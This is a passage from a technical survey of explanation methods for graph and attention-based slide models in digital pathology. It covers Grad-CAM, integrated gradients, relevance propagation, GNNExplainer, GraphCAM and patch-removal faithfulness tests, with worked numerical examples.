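Grad-CAM was designed for image networks, and Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a version for graphs. Jaume, Pati and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, give the formulas for cell graphs. They first compute a weight for each feature $k$ at a layer, the average over all nodes of the gradient of the predicted class's logit $y$:

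$$w_k = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{n \in V} \frac{\partial y}{\partial H_{n,k}}$$

Here $H_{n,k}$ is feature $k$ of node $n$ at that layer, and $|V|$ is the number of nodes. They then multiply each node's features by these weights, add up the results and replace negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k H_{v,k}\Big)$$

If the model ends with a plain average and a linear classifier, the total before the ReLU is exactly what node $v$ adds to the logit. This doesn't hold with attention pooling, where each node's gradient depends on its attention weight. Grad-CAM's averaging step gives every node the same feature weights, so the differences in attention disappear. In the earlier example, three patches with attention weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 contributed 1.00, 0.07 and −0.20 to the logit. With the attention weights held fixed, Grad-CAM gives 1.67, 0.03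 and 0. It ranks the patches correctly, but it overstates patch A and makes patch C, which was evidence against cancer, look irrelevant. A variant, Grad-CAM++, weights the nodes' gradients individually, but Jaume and colleagues apply the same ReLU afterwards.

The formula works at any layer, so the developer has to choose where to apply it. Jaume and colleagues average the node scores over all graph layers to get a smoother map, but this averaging combines scores that describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. *Explainable and Position-Aware Learning in Digital Pathology* (Aryal and Yahyasoltani, 2023) uses a single late layer instead. Its model for prostate and kidney slides joins neighbouring patches into a graph and applies two rounds of message passing that take account of position, followed by two rounds with edge attention. The map is computed at an attention layer, where a node's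 features already include information from patches at least three steps away.

Aryal and Yahyasoltani describe the resulting map as based on attention scores, but in their formula edge attention affects the map only indirectly, by changing the features that each node receives from its neighbours. They compared the maps with annotations by eye on two prostate slides and found a good match. However, the three-node example shows why a map at this layer can't locate evidence more precisely than to a node's neighbourhood.

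### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

A gradient describes the model only near its current input, so it can mislead when the output has levelled off. Suppose a model's output rises with the amount of tumour until that amount reaches 1, and then stays constant. At a tumour amount of 3 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though the tumour is the whole reason for the prediction.

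Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and zero for the rest. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the tumour its full score of 1. In general, the scores add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the slide and the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a limited number of points, often 50.

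Each score is therefore a share of the difference between the actual and baseline outputs, so it depends on the baseline. For the three-node chain with a baseline of zeros, the scores are 0.83, 0 and 0, as before. With a baseline of 1 for every patch, the baseline output is 1 and the scores become 0.56, −0.44 and −0.28. Patch b goes from irrelevant to strongly negative because it has less tumour than the new baseline. Both maps are valid, but they use different baselines, and a pathologist who sees only the colours can't tell which.

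A list of zeros is a poor reference for real patch features. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out that no real patch produces such a list, so it may have an unintended meaning to the model. They also reject the dataset average, which favours the most common class, and random patches, which may come from the same class as the slide. Instead, they use patches from about 30 slides of the opposite class, so they compare a slide with tumour to normal tissue.

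The choice of baseline determines which faults a map can reveal. The invented classifier from earlier tells cancer from benign tissue by the scanner's trace. If the baseline patches come from the same scanner as the slide, the trace is nearly the same in both, so $x_i - x'_i$ is close to zero for the features that carry it and the trace receives almost no attribution. If they come from the other hospital's scanner, every patch on the slide receives some attribution for the trace. A developer looking for scanner bias would benefit from computing both maps.

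Vu and colleagues also change the quantity that the method explains. Their contrastive version replaces the output $F$ with the squared distance between the current logits and those of the baseline:

$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \lVert f(\gamma(\alpha)) - f(x')\rVert^2}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$$

Here $f$ gives the logits of all classes. The scores now add up to the squared distance between the slide's logits and the baseline's. Squaring gives more weight to gradients at points on the path where the logits are far from the baseline's. A positive score means that a feature helped move the logits away from the baseline's, in whichever direction they went. For a linear model with one logit, the contrastive score is the ordinary score multiplied by $F(x) - F(x')$, so the two maps differ only in scale and possibly sign.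 In the chain with a baseline of 1, the contrastive scores are −0.09, 0.07 and 0.05, with every sign flipped. Any improvement in the ranking of patches must come from the model's non-linearity or from the use of several logits.

Vu and colleagues score each patch by averaging the absolute values of its feature scores. This discards the sign, so their map does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. It also breaks completeness, because a patch with one feature at +2 and another at −2 adds nothing to the total but gets the same colour as a patch with two features at +2. Adding up the signed scores would preserve both the sign and completeness without extra computation.

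The paper tested these methods on CLAM and another attention-pooling model, neither of which has a graph. The formulas also work on a graph model, but the baseline is harder to choose. The usual procedure changes the node features and keeps the edges, so the baseline would consist of patches from 30 slides placed at random on the graph of another slide. Message passing would then mix features from tissue that never lies side by side. A region of real tissue from one normal slide might be a better baseline, although its graph would rarely have the same shape.

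### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't use gradients. It treats the logit as a quantity to share out, and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input. At each layer, every unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it. Jaume and colleagues use this rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{f_i\,|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k f_k\,|w_{kj}|}\,R_j$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance that $j$ passes back. The fractions for each $j$ sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

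Extending LRP to a graph only requires applying the same rule to message passing, which is also a weighted sum. Their model adds the average of a node's neighbours to the node, so the weight is 1 for the node itself, one divided by the number of neighbours for each neighbour, and 0 for all other nodes. In the three-node chain, LRP first divides the output of 0.83 into 0.50 for a and 0.33 for b, which is the misleading map from the table. One step further back, it reassigns b's 0.33 to a because b's updated value came entirely from a, so a ends with 0.83.

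The rule as written gives a share of the relevance to features that lower a unit's value, because it uses the absolute values of the weights. Suppose two features both equal 1 and reach a unit with weights of 2 and −1. The second feature lowers the unit's value but receives a third of the relevance. A rule that counted only positive weights would give it nothing, and a rule that kept the signs would give it a negative share. The paper's stated aim is to find the inputs that contribute positively, so the absolute values seem to work against that aim. They may be one reason why the paper's LRP maps marked most of the nuclei in an image as relevant.

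Other versions of LRP do keep negative evidence. In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) adapted LRP to slide models, including models whose patches exchange information. In their view, an explanation should separate positive from negative evidence, rank patches by their effect, and let a patch's score depend on what else is on the slide. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues later found LRP and some other methods more faithful than attention maps on slide models without a graph.

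### GNNExplainer's learned mask

The methods so far calculate scores from a finished prediction. *GNNExplainer* (2019) instead searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the prediction. A graph has far too many possible subgraphs to try them all, so the method learns a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that fade parts of the graph in or out. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) writes the masked graph as

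$$\big(X \odot \sigma(M^x),\; A \odot \sigma(M^a)\big)$$

where $X$ holds the node features, $A$ records the edges, $M^x$ and $M^a$ are the learned masks, $\sigma$ squeezes each mask value into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The original method adjusts the masks to make the model as certain of its prediction as possible on the masked graph, while penalties keep the masks small and push their values towards 0 or 1.

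Jaume and colleagues mask nodes instead of edges. Their reasoning is that nuclei mean something to a pathologist, whereas the developer draws the edges by a rule of thumb, and that the nuclei behind a diagnosis need not be connected. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} + 0.005\sum_{i}\sigma(M_i) + 0.1\,H\big(\sigma(M)\big)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}$ penalises any difference between the predictions for the masked and the full graph. The next term adds 0.005 to the loss for every node kept, and the entropy term $H$ is lowest when every mask value is close to 0 or 1. The search takes up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the predicted class changes.

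A node's mask value shows whether the search kept the node, not how much the node added to the logit. If a slide contains two similar nests of tumour and either is enough for a prediction of cancer, dropping one lowers the size penalty. The map would then show one nest in red and the other in blue, and a second search from a different starting point could reverse the colours. According to the original paper, the search usually ends in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves but that may not be the best one. A prediction of "benign" often rests on the absence of tumour, so almost any handful of normal cells could preserve it, and the choice among them may be arbitrary.

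The early stopping also ensures that the masked graph always has the same predicted class as the full one, so their agreement isn't evidence that the map is right. The crispness of GNNExplainer's maps isn't evidence either, because the loss rewards it.

The settings would need adjustment for whole slides. The cell graphs had 1,468 nodes on average, so the penalty for keeping every node was about 7.3. On a slide with 10,000 patches it would be 50, and the search might discard relevant tissue to reduce it. The method is also slow, since one map may need 1,000 passes through the model, compared with about 50 for integrated gradients and one for Grad-CAM.

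### GraphCAM, step by step

GraphCAM, developed by Zheng and colleagues, is one of the few methods designed for graphs of whole slides. It explains one type of model, a graph layer followed by a transformer. In their study, the model classifies lung slides as normal tissue or one of two types of cancer.

The model begins with a single round of message passing, called a graph convolution, over patches of 512 by 512 pixels:

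$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat{A} F W\big)$$

$F$ contains the patch features, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\hat{A}$ averages each patch with its neighbours, adjusting for how many neighbours each has. At ×20 magnification a patch is about 0.26 millimetres wide, so after this averaging each node describes a block of tissue about 0.8 millimetres across.

A transformer compares every node with every other, which takes too much memory for thousands of patches. The model therefore merges the nodes into a few hundred clusters by a step called min-cut pooling. It learns an assignment matrix $S$, in which $S_{ik}$ is the degree to which patch $i$ belongs to cluster $k$. An extra term in training rewards clusters that have many edges inside them and few edges between them. The features of each cluster are the weighted sum of its members' features:

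$$X^{\mathrm{pool}} = S^\top H$$

The transformer then takes the clusters and one additional element, the class token, which initially represents no tissue. In each of three blocks, every element collects information from the others according to eight tables of attention weights $A^{(l)}$, called heads. The classifier predicts from the final state of the class token.

To explain the prediction, GraphCAM computes two numbers for every entry in every attention table: its gradient for the chosen class, and its relevance $R^{(l)}$, obtained by a form of relevance propagation. It multiplies the two, averages over the heads, and adds the identity matrix $I$, because each element also carries its own information forward:

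$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(l)} \odot R^{(l)}\big) + I, \qquad C = \prod_{l=1}^{3}\bar{A}^{(l)}$$

Multiplying the three matrices sums the contributions of all the routes by which information could reach the class token. If the value from cluster 1 to cluster 2 is 0.3 in one block, and the value from cluster 2 to the class token is 0.5 in the next, that route adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to cluster 1's score. The class token's row of $C$ gives one score $c_k$ for each cluster. Because the gradients are computed for one class, the developer can draw a separate map for each possible diagnosis.

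Finally, GraphCAM uses the assignment matrix to transfer the scores from the clusters to the patches:

$$r_i = \sum_k S_{ik}\, c_k$$

This step loses detail because every patch that belongs entirely to one cluster receives that cluster's score. Suppose a cluster has ten such patches, a tumour fills one of them, and the cluster's score is 0.8. All ten patches get 0.8, and the map shows about 0.65 square millimetres of tissue in the same strong colour. A patch that belongs half to this cluster and half to one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.5, so it looks like moderate evidence regardless of what it contains.

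The transfer also copies a cluster's relevance to each of its patches instead of dividing it among them, so a large cluster colours more of the slide than a small one with the same score. A smooth, continuous region on a GraphCAM map may therefore reflect how the model grouped the patches more than where the evidence lies. LRP could avoid much of this loss because a cluster's features are a sum over its patches. It could divide the cluster's relevance in proportion to what each patch added, then continue back through the graph convolution to the raw patches. GraphCAM stops before that layer, so its scores also have the neighbour problem shown in the three-node chain.

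The scores are products of gradients and relevance, and no step in the formula ties a value of 0.8 to any frequency. The formula therefore doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' description of the colours as the probability that a region is associated with the class. The maps overlapped well with a pathologist's outlines of tumour, but that doesn't make the individual values probabilities.

The paper also shows two slides on which the model misclassified one cancer type as the other, and notes that the maps may not be interpretable in such cases. A faithful map of a wrong prediction may well look strange, so this does not necessarily count against the method.

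### What a map of nodes leaves out

A map with one number per node doesn't show how the edges contribute to a prediction. In the three-node chain, LRP passes 0.50 of the output back to a directly and 0.33 through b, but the map shows only the total, 0.83. Cutting the edge between a and b would raise the output to 1, so the edge affects this prediction even though b's score is zero. When a diagnosis depends on tissue architecture, this missing information could be what a pathologist most wants to check. GNNExplainer's original edge mask supplies some of it, but a highlighted edge would be hard to interpret because developers usually draw edges by distance alone.

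Node maps also can't show how a model combines evidence from different nodes. Suppose one model predicts cancer only if tissue types A and B are both present, while another predicts it if either is present. On a slide with both, each model outputs 1. A and B are interchangeable in each model, so any method that divides the output fairly between them assigns 0.5 to each, and the two maps are identical. But if B were missing, only the second model would still predict cancer.

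Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Symb-xMIL*, try to describe such combinations as logical rules. They sort a slide's patches into a few tissue types and run the trained model on every possible selection of those types. Three types give eight selections, including the empty one. They then compare the model's outputs with a list of rules built from AND, OR and NOT. For each rule $q$, they compute an alignment score:

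$$r(q) = \mathrm{corr}_{S}\big(\lambda_q(S),\, f(X_S)\big)$$

Here $f(X_S)$ is the model's output when its input contains only the tissue types in selection $S$, and $\lambda_q(S)$ is 1 if the selection satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. The rule with the highest correlation becomes the explanation for that slide. With three tissue types, there are 39 different rules.

On artificial sets of digit images, the method recovered the rule behind the labels in all three tasks. When a set was positive only if it contained both a 4 and a 7, the correct rule had a mean alignment of 0.951, compared with 0.761 for the next-best rule. The explanations were unstable at first because the researchers had trained the models only on sets of 30 images, and accuracy fell as low as 15% on some smaller sets. Training on sets of varying size fixed this. The problem matters for any method that shows a model only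 part of its usual input.

Luo and colleagues then examined a model that detects breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes with an AUC of 0.995. They divided patches into pure tumour, normal tissue, and mixed patches at the edge of a tumour or around a tiny one. The 160 slides with cancer fell into four groups. In the largest group (68 slides), either tumour or mixed patches alone were enough for a positive prediction, as one would hope. In another 41 slides, mostly with very small metastases, the prediction depended on the mixed patches. In a group of 26 slides, nearly all with large metastases, the most common rule was "not normal", meaning that normal tissue counted as evidence against cancer.

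The remaining 25 slides are more worrying because their most common rule was "normal or mixed", so the model seemed to treat some normal tissue as evidence of cancer. To test this, the researchers copied normal patches from these slides into cancer-free slides, matched to rule out differences in laboratory preparation and scanning. The prediction changed to cancer in 21 of 25 cases. This is strong evidence that something in the patches drives the prediction, and it would be hard to get from a map alone. The signal may not be spurious, though, because some "normal" patches could contain tumour that the annotators missed. The paper mentions a slide with two similar-looking pieces of tissue, only one of which the annotators had marked as tumour.

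Ordinary LRP maps of example slides generally agreed with the rules, so a careful reader might have found the same fault one slide at a time. The rules' main advantage is that a developer can compare them across a whole dataset. An exploratory analysis used a model trained to detect human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck cancer, and grouped patients by their rule scores. The groups differed in survival slightly more than patients with and without the virus did (p = 0.04 against 0.06), but about 9% of random groupings with the same mix of patients did as well.

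A rule's name shouldn't be taken too literally. When Luo and colleagues removed NOT from the list of rules, the slides formed almost the same groups, but "not normal" became "mixed or tumour", which no longer refers to evidence against cancer. Correlation also ignores the size of changes in the model's output, so a model whose output moved only between 0.50 and 0.52 could match a rule perfectly. The list of rules grows quickly with the number of tissue types. Five types allow up to 200 rules and require 32 runs of the model per slide.

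These experiments used TransMIL without a graph and without its usual position module. A rule such as "tumour and normal" therefore means only that both are somewhere on the slide, whether or not they touch. The method would run on a graph model, but removing a tissue type would also remove its edges. The output could then change because the tissue was missing or because its neighbours had lost connections, and the alignment score would not distinguish between the two.

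### Nodes with readable features

Integrated gradients assigns a score to every feature of every patch, but an encoder's features have no names, so the developer adds up each patch's scores. The total shows which patches mattered but not which features. Weers, Berger and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *From Pixels to Histopathology* by building a graph whose nodes have a small set of understandable features chosen for clinical relevance.

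The nodes are regions that follow the tissue's natural boundaries, rather than squares on a grid. The method merges neighbouring regions where the tissue is uniform and keeps small ones where it varies, such as at the edge of a tumour. A graph attention network then predicts the cancer's stage or the patient's survival. The model performed about as well as a large pretrained pathology model with less than 1/300 as much training data, so models can use readable features without losing much accuracy on these tasks.

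With such a model, the attribution is a table with a row for each region and a column for each property. Adding up each row gives the region scores shown in the usual map, while a column's total shows how much a property, such as nuclear size, contributed over the whole slide. A pathologist could then make a specific objection, for example that the nuclei in a region are not enlarged, or that their size should not matter for this diagnosis.

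However, named features do not make the attribution faithful. If two properties usually occur together, such as large nuclei and coarse chromatin, a model may rely on either one, and another training run might shift the credit between them. A program that outlines nuclei badly on a pale slide will report the wrong size, and the model will still use that number as nuclear size. Learned embeddings also guide the merging of regions, so features that nobody can interpret still affect which pieces of tissue share a node. And because the network passes messages between regions, a developer has to compute the scores at the original features. After the first round, a column that began as nuclear size in one region contains a mixture of properties from that region and its neighbours, so its name no longer applies.

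## Tests that remove highlighted patches and rerun the model

If a map is faithful, removing the patches it ranks highest should change the prediction more than removing the same number of other patches. Researchers can check this on any slide using only the slide, the map and the trained model, without a pathologist's annotations. Most of the large tests used slide models without a graph, and removing a node from a graph causes additional problems.

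### Patch flipping

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call their version of the test patch flipping. They rank a slide's patches by map score and divide them into 100 groups of equal size. They remove the highest-scoring group, rerun the model, remove the next group, and continue until no patches are left. Then they go back to the full slide and remove the groups in the opposite order, starting with the lowest scores. This produces two curves of the model's output. With a faithful map, the output drops quickly when the important patches go first and stays high when they go last, so the test score is the area between the curves:

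$$\mathrm{SRG} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100}\Big[f\big(X_m^{\text{lowest first}}\big) - f\big(X_m^{\text{highest first}}\big)\Big]$$

SRG stands for symmetric relevance gain, $X_m$ is the set of patches left after $m$ steps, and $f$ is the model's output. A random ranking has an SRG of zero on average, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

In the three-patch example slide from the discussion of attention, patches A, B and C have attention weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and class scores of +5, +0.1 and −2. The table gives the logit as the patches are removed one at a time.

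| Map | Order of removal | Full slide | Two left | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-patch score | Highest first: A, B, C | 0.87 | −0.16 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Single-patch score | Lowest first: C, B, A | 0.87 | 1.19 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Attention | Highest first: B, A, C | 0.87 | 2.67 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Attention | Lowest first: C, A, B | 0.87 | 1.19 | 0.10 | 0 |

The area between the curves is 2.78 for the single-patch scores and 0.21 for attention. Attention does badly because it ranks B above A, and removing B raises the logit instead of lowering it.

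Patch flipping uses only the order of the scores. Two maps that rank the patches the same way get the same result, even if one gives a single patch 90% of the credit and the other spreads the credit almost evenly. A good result therefore supports the order of the colours on a map but not their intensity. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues say future tests should check the size of the scores.

When a test removes part of a photograph, software has to fill the hole with something, such as grey pixels, and the model may react to the filling. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that slide models avoid this problem because they already handle slides with very different numbers of patches, so a slide with some patches missing is still a normal input. This argument is convincing for the early steps of removal, but less so for the last ones, when only a handful of patches remains. In the digit experiments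 behind the logical rules described earlier, models trained only on sets of 30 images became very inaccurate on some smaller sets. A developer could check for this by running the model on random subsets of each size before trusting the ends of the curves.

### Six methods on sixty models

The benchmark covers ten datasets. Four are used for classification (lymph node metastases, lung cancer subtype, HPV infection and TP53 mutation), two for predicting a continuous value (a score for defective DNA repair and the activity of a gene), and four for predicting survival. For each dataset, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained models with two patch encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, and three architectures. The architectures were plain attention pooling, a transformer, in which patches exchange information, and MambaMIL, which passes the patches through a sequence model before attention pooling. None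 of the resulting 60 combinations uses a graph.

On every test slide they ranked six methods and a random ordering by SRG, from 1 for the best to 7 for the worst. Single-patch scores had a mean rank of 1.8, relevance propagation 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention and two simple gradient methods had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. The seven ranks on a slide add up to 28, so the random ordering must have had a mean rank between about 5 and 6.6, close to those of attention and the simple gradient methods. A separate analysis of the size of the differences also put the first three methods in a stronger group and the other three, with the random ordering, in a weaker one.

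Attention was more competitive in classification than in the other tasks, probably because most of the evidence in tumour detection pushes the prediction in the same direction. It then matters less that attention does not show whether a patch raises or lowers the prediction. In a model that predicts a DNA repair score, tissue that raises the predicted score and tissue that lowers it can both receive high attention. When models for that task used attention pooling, attention maps were no more faithful than random on many slides.

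The choice of architecture affected the ranking of methods most. Single-patch scores did best with attention pooling and MambaMIL, while relevance propagation did best with the transformer. Single-patch scores also did best in regression and survival tasks. In classification, they performed about as well as relevance propagation, and integrated gradients did worse. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend running the test on several methods for each new application.

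Single-patch scores do well with attention pooling partly because of arithmetic. If the classifier is linear, the logit for any remaining set of patches is a weighted average of their single-patch scores. Removing the patch with the lowest score can only raise this average, and removing the one with the highest can only lower it, so both curves always move in the right direction. This no longer holds when patches exchange information, as they do in the transformer and in graph models, where a node scored alone has lost its neighbours. The top ranking of single-patch scores is therefore the result least likely to carry over to graphs. Relevance propagation looks more promising, but the benchmark can't confirm that it works as well on graphs.

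The researchers who ran the benchmark had also adapted relevance propagation to slide models, so they had some stake in the result. However, a simpler method performed better overall than theirs, and the leading methods outperformed attention by a large margin.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Patch flipping scores a whole ranking, but a pathologist usually looks only at the reddest patches. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, therefore tested selected subsets. They call a subset $S$ of the slide $X$ sufficient if the model gives nearly the same output for $S$ alone, and necessary if the output changes when $S$ is missing:

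$$|f(X_S) - f(X)| \le \delta_s \qquad\qquad |f(X_{\text{without } S}) - f(X)| \ge \delta_n$$

The thresholds $\delta_s$ and $\delta_n$ set how small or large the change must be. Setting $S$ to the whole slide always satisfies the sufficiency condition, so a useful subset must also be small.

The test used nine models on nine datasets. None of the models is described as a graph network. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

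| How the patches were chosen | Change when only these are kept | Change when these are removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest gradient saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |

Five of the nine datasets are for predicting survival, for which macro-F1 isn't defined, so the averages probably combine macro-F1 with the measure used for survival. Still, keeping only the most attended patches clearly preserves the prediction much better than keeping random ones, though performance drops somewhat, and the models do nearly as well when the most attended patches are removed.

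Attention did better in these results than in the benchmark, where it came close to random. Li and Su examined only the top of the ranking and measured accuracy over a dataset, whereas patch flipping tracks the output for each slide through the whole ranking in both directions. Attention may well rank relevant tissue near the top but order the remaining patches poorly.

### When several sets of patches are enough

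The small loss after removing the most attended patches could mean that attention highlighted the wrong patches, or that the slide contains more evidence than the model needs. Li and Su examined the second possibility on BRACS, a dataset of breast lesions, using a model with plain attention pooling. They searched each slide for a small set of patches that kept the predicted class and lowered its probability by no more than 0.05. Then they set those patches aside and searched the rest of the slide for another such set.

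With sets of eight patches, 72.67% of slides had at least two separate sets that each preserved the prediction, and about half had at least three. The share with two or more sets fell to 51% for sets of 16 patches and 29% for sets of 32, probably because each larger set used up more of the available evidence. When the eight patches were chosen at random, fewer than 1% of slides had two sets that preserved the prediction, so the result depends on which patches are chosen.

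Choosing patches by attention worked nearly as well by this count. On 70.89% of slides in this dataset, the procedure found at least two sufficient sets of eight patches among the most attended ones. But choosing by attention preserved the prediction less closely, with an average loss of probability of 0.077 compared with 0.018 for the direct search.

This redundancy limits what a pathologist can learn from any single map. In the earlier example, a slide has two nests of tumour, and either is enough for a prediction of cancer. A pathologist might decide that the reddest nest is an artefact, but the prediction could still stand because the model would have made it from the other nest alone. If the map colours both nests red, the software would have to remove each one alone and then both together to show whether the prediction depends on having both. It could also outline each set of patches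 that is sufficient for the prediction in a different colour, although finding these sets takes many runs of the model.

Redundancy can also make a correct map fail the necessity test. If the map highlights only one of the two nests, removing that nest changes nothing, so the map appears to have found nothing important. The sufficiency test doesn't have this problem, so the loss of 0.078 when only the most attended patches remain is stronger evidence against attention than the small change of 0.033 when they are removed.

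### Training a model to rely on its highlighted patches

As a remedy, Li and Su train the model and the selection of evidence together. A small network gives each patch a gate $\pi_i$ between 0 and 1, which controls how much the patch can influence the prediction. Training penalizes an average gate above 0.05, so the model learns to predict from about 5% of the slide.

The selection should also cover eight short descriptions of tissue features, such as "gland formation" and "necrotic tumor cells". A pretrained model that links pathology images with text supplies a numerical version of each description, and a trained layer then gives every patch $i$ a match score $r_{im}$ for description $m$. The coverage of the description is

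$$v_m = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \pi_i\, r_{im}\big)$$

Two fully selected patches with match scores of 0.5 give a coverage of 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875, so each similar patch adds less than the one before. When the trained model runs on a new slide, the software keeps the patches with gates above 0.5, then adds more until every description reaches a coverage of 0.95.

The selected patches did much better on both tests. Keeping only these patches raised the score by 0.004, and removing them lowered it by 0.176. Prediction also improved slightly, by an average of 0.024 in macro-F1. On BRACS, with about 5% of patches in each selection, macro-F1 was 0.748 for the trained selection, 0.597 for the most attended patches, and 0.628 for patches chosen by occlusion, which hides patches to see how the output changes.

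These results show that training can concentrate a prediction in a few patches, but they don't explain an existing classifier. Most of this concentration seems to come from the limit on the number of patches. On BRACS, removing the selected patches caused a loss of 0.090 with a simple selector and 0.318 once the limit was added. Adding the text descriptions at a later stage increased this loss only from 0.377 to 0.403.

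The coverage rule does not guarantee that a selected patch shows a named feature. Under Li and Su's settings, a patch with no similarity to a description still gets a match score of 0.23, and twelve such patches reach a coverage of 0.96. The software could therefore meet its target for "necrotic tumor cells" on a slide without necrosis. A pathologist should treat the selected patches as the tissue the model used, and check separately what that tissue contains.

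In *CAR-MIL*, the second set of attention weights that Chraki and colleagues train to show contradicting evidence is also meant to improve the first set. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{diff}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}$$

The first term is the usual classification error. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{diff}}$ falls as the main attention weights produce more evidence for the correct class than the second set, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}$ falls as the two sets of raw attention scores become more alike. The model must therefore learn which small shifts in attention weaken the prediction. The earlier method CIA-MIL compares the learned attention with random attention instead, which gives less control over what changes.

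On slides, the best versions of CAR-MIL raised the AUC for TP53 mutation from 0.740 to 0.781 and balanced accuracy on BRACS from 38.2% to 43.1%. Results varied considerably between runs, and gains on easier tasks were small. No competing attention method was significantly better than CAR-MIL in statistical tests, but this does not show that CAR-MIL was significantly better than the others.

Chraki and colleagues also removed patches in order of importance from correctly classified examples. CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily, as it should, and CIA-MIL behaved much like it, but with ordinary attention pooling confidence did not fall consistently. The comparison isn't quite even, because the patches were ranked differently. For CAR-MIL, they used the difference between the two sets of attention scores, which can be positive or negative, while for ordinary attention pooling they used the raw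 weights, which have no sign. The three-patch example shows that unsigned weights can produce this kind of irregular curve. Ranking the ordinary model's patches by single-patch score would show how much of the improvement came from the new training.

The second attention map also needs careful interpretation. Chraki and colleagues compared the two sets of scores with two similarity measures. With one measure, the maps on BRACS slides were strongly opposed (a correlation of −0.67). With the other, the correlation averaged 0.20 and varied widely. A pathologist could reasonably read an opposed map as evidence against the diagnosis, but it would be unsafe to read a map that way if it merely differs from the first.

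Neither CAR-MIL nor Li and Su's method used a graph in these experiments. Both could be added to a graph model that pools by attention, but message passing would then let a selected patch's representation depend on tissue outside the selection.

### Which prediction the evidence should preserve

A sufficiency test compares the model's output for a few patches with a reference prediction, most naturally the prediction for the full slide. Some software first reduces the slide to a pool of candidate patches and chooses the evidence from that pool. The chosen patches can then match the prediction for the pool but not the prediction for the full slide.

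Suppose the model gives a probability of cancer of 0.90 for the full slide, 0.70 for the pool and 0.68 for the final selection. If the allowed error is 0.05, the selection fails when compared with the full slide, a difference of 0.22, but passes when compared with the pool, a difference of 0.02.

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *CHARTER*, measured how much this choice matters. They formed one pool of 1,024 patches by keeping those whose features had the largest overall magnitude inside the model, and another of the same size by choosing patches at random. They then drew 32 patches at random from each pool and counted how often the model's output for those patches agreed with the reference. The 15 comparisons covered nine models on lung cancer subtypes, three on TP53 mutation and three on a marker of colorectal cancer, and none of these models used a graph.

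Changing the reference reversed the result in 4 of the 15 comparisons. Two kept the same winner, and the other nine had no clear winner under at least one reference. In all four reversals, the random pool did better when the reference was the full slide, and the magnitude-based pool did better when each pool served as its own reference. In one model for TP53 mutation, the magnitude-based pool went from 18.8 percentage points behind to 19.4 points ahead.

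The filtering explains much of this. On the TP53 task, the magnitude-based filter moved the predicted probabilities by 0.16 to 0.23 on average, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the random pool. A selection from the filtered pool could agree well with that pool's prediction even though the prediction had already moved away from the original. Jung and colleagues prove that switching references can't change the error by more than the filtering changed the prediction. If developers report that shift, readers can see how much the choice of reference could matter.

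Jung and colleagues compared ways of filtering patches, not explanation methods, and drew the final patches at random, so their four reversals don't mean that a quarter of published comparisons between maps are wrong. When they used the models' own scores to choose the patches in four of the lung cancer comparisons, none reversed. Their experiment does show that an unstated reference can decide the result, so a map intended to explain a slide's diagnosis needs to be tested against the prediction for the whole slide.

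### Removing a node from a graph

Removing a patch from an unordered set leaves the input features of every other patch unchanged, but removing one from a graph also removes its edges, so message passing gives different results for nearby patches. The earlier three-patch chain a–b–c, where only a contains tumour and the output is 0.83, shows how large this effect can be.

There are at least three reasonable ways to remove a patch, and they give different outputs:

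| How the patch is removed | Output without a | Output without b | Output without c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the node and its edges, then recompute | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Keep the node but set its features to zero | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Leave the node out of the final pooling only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

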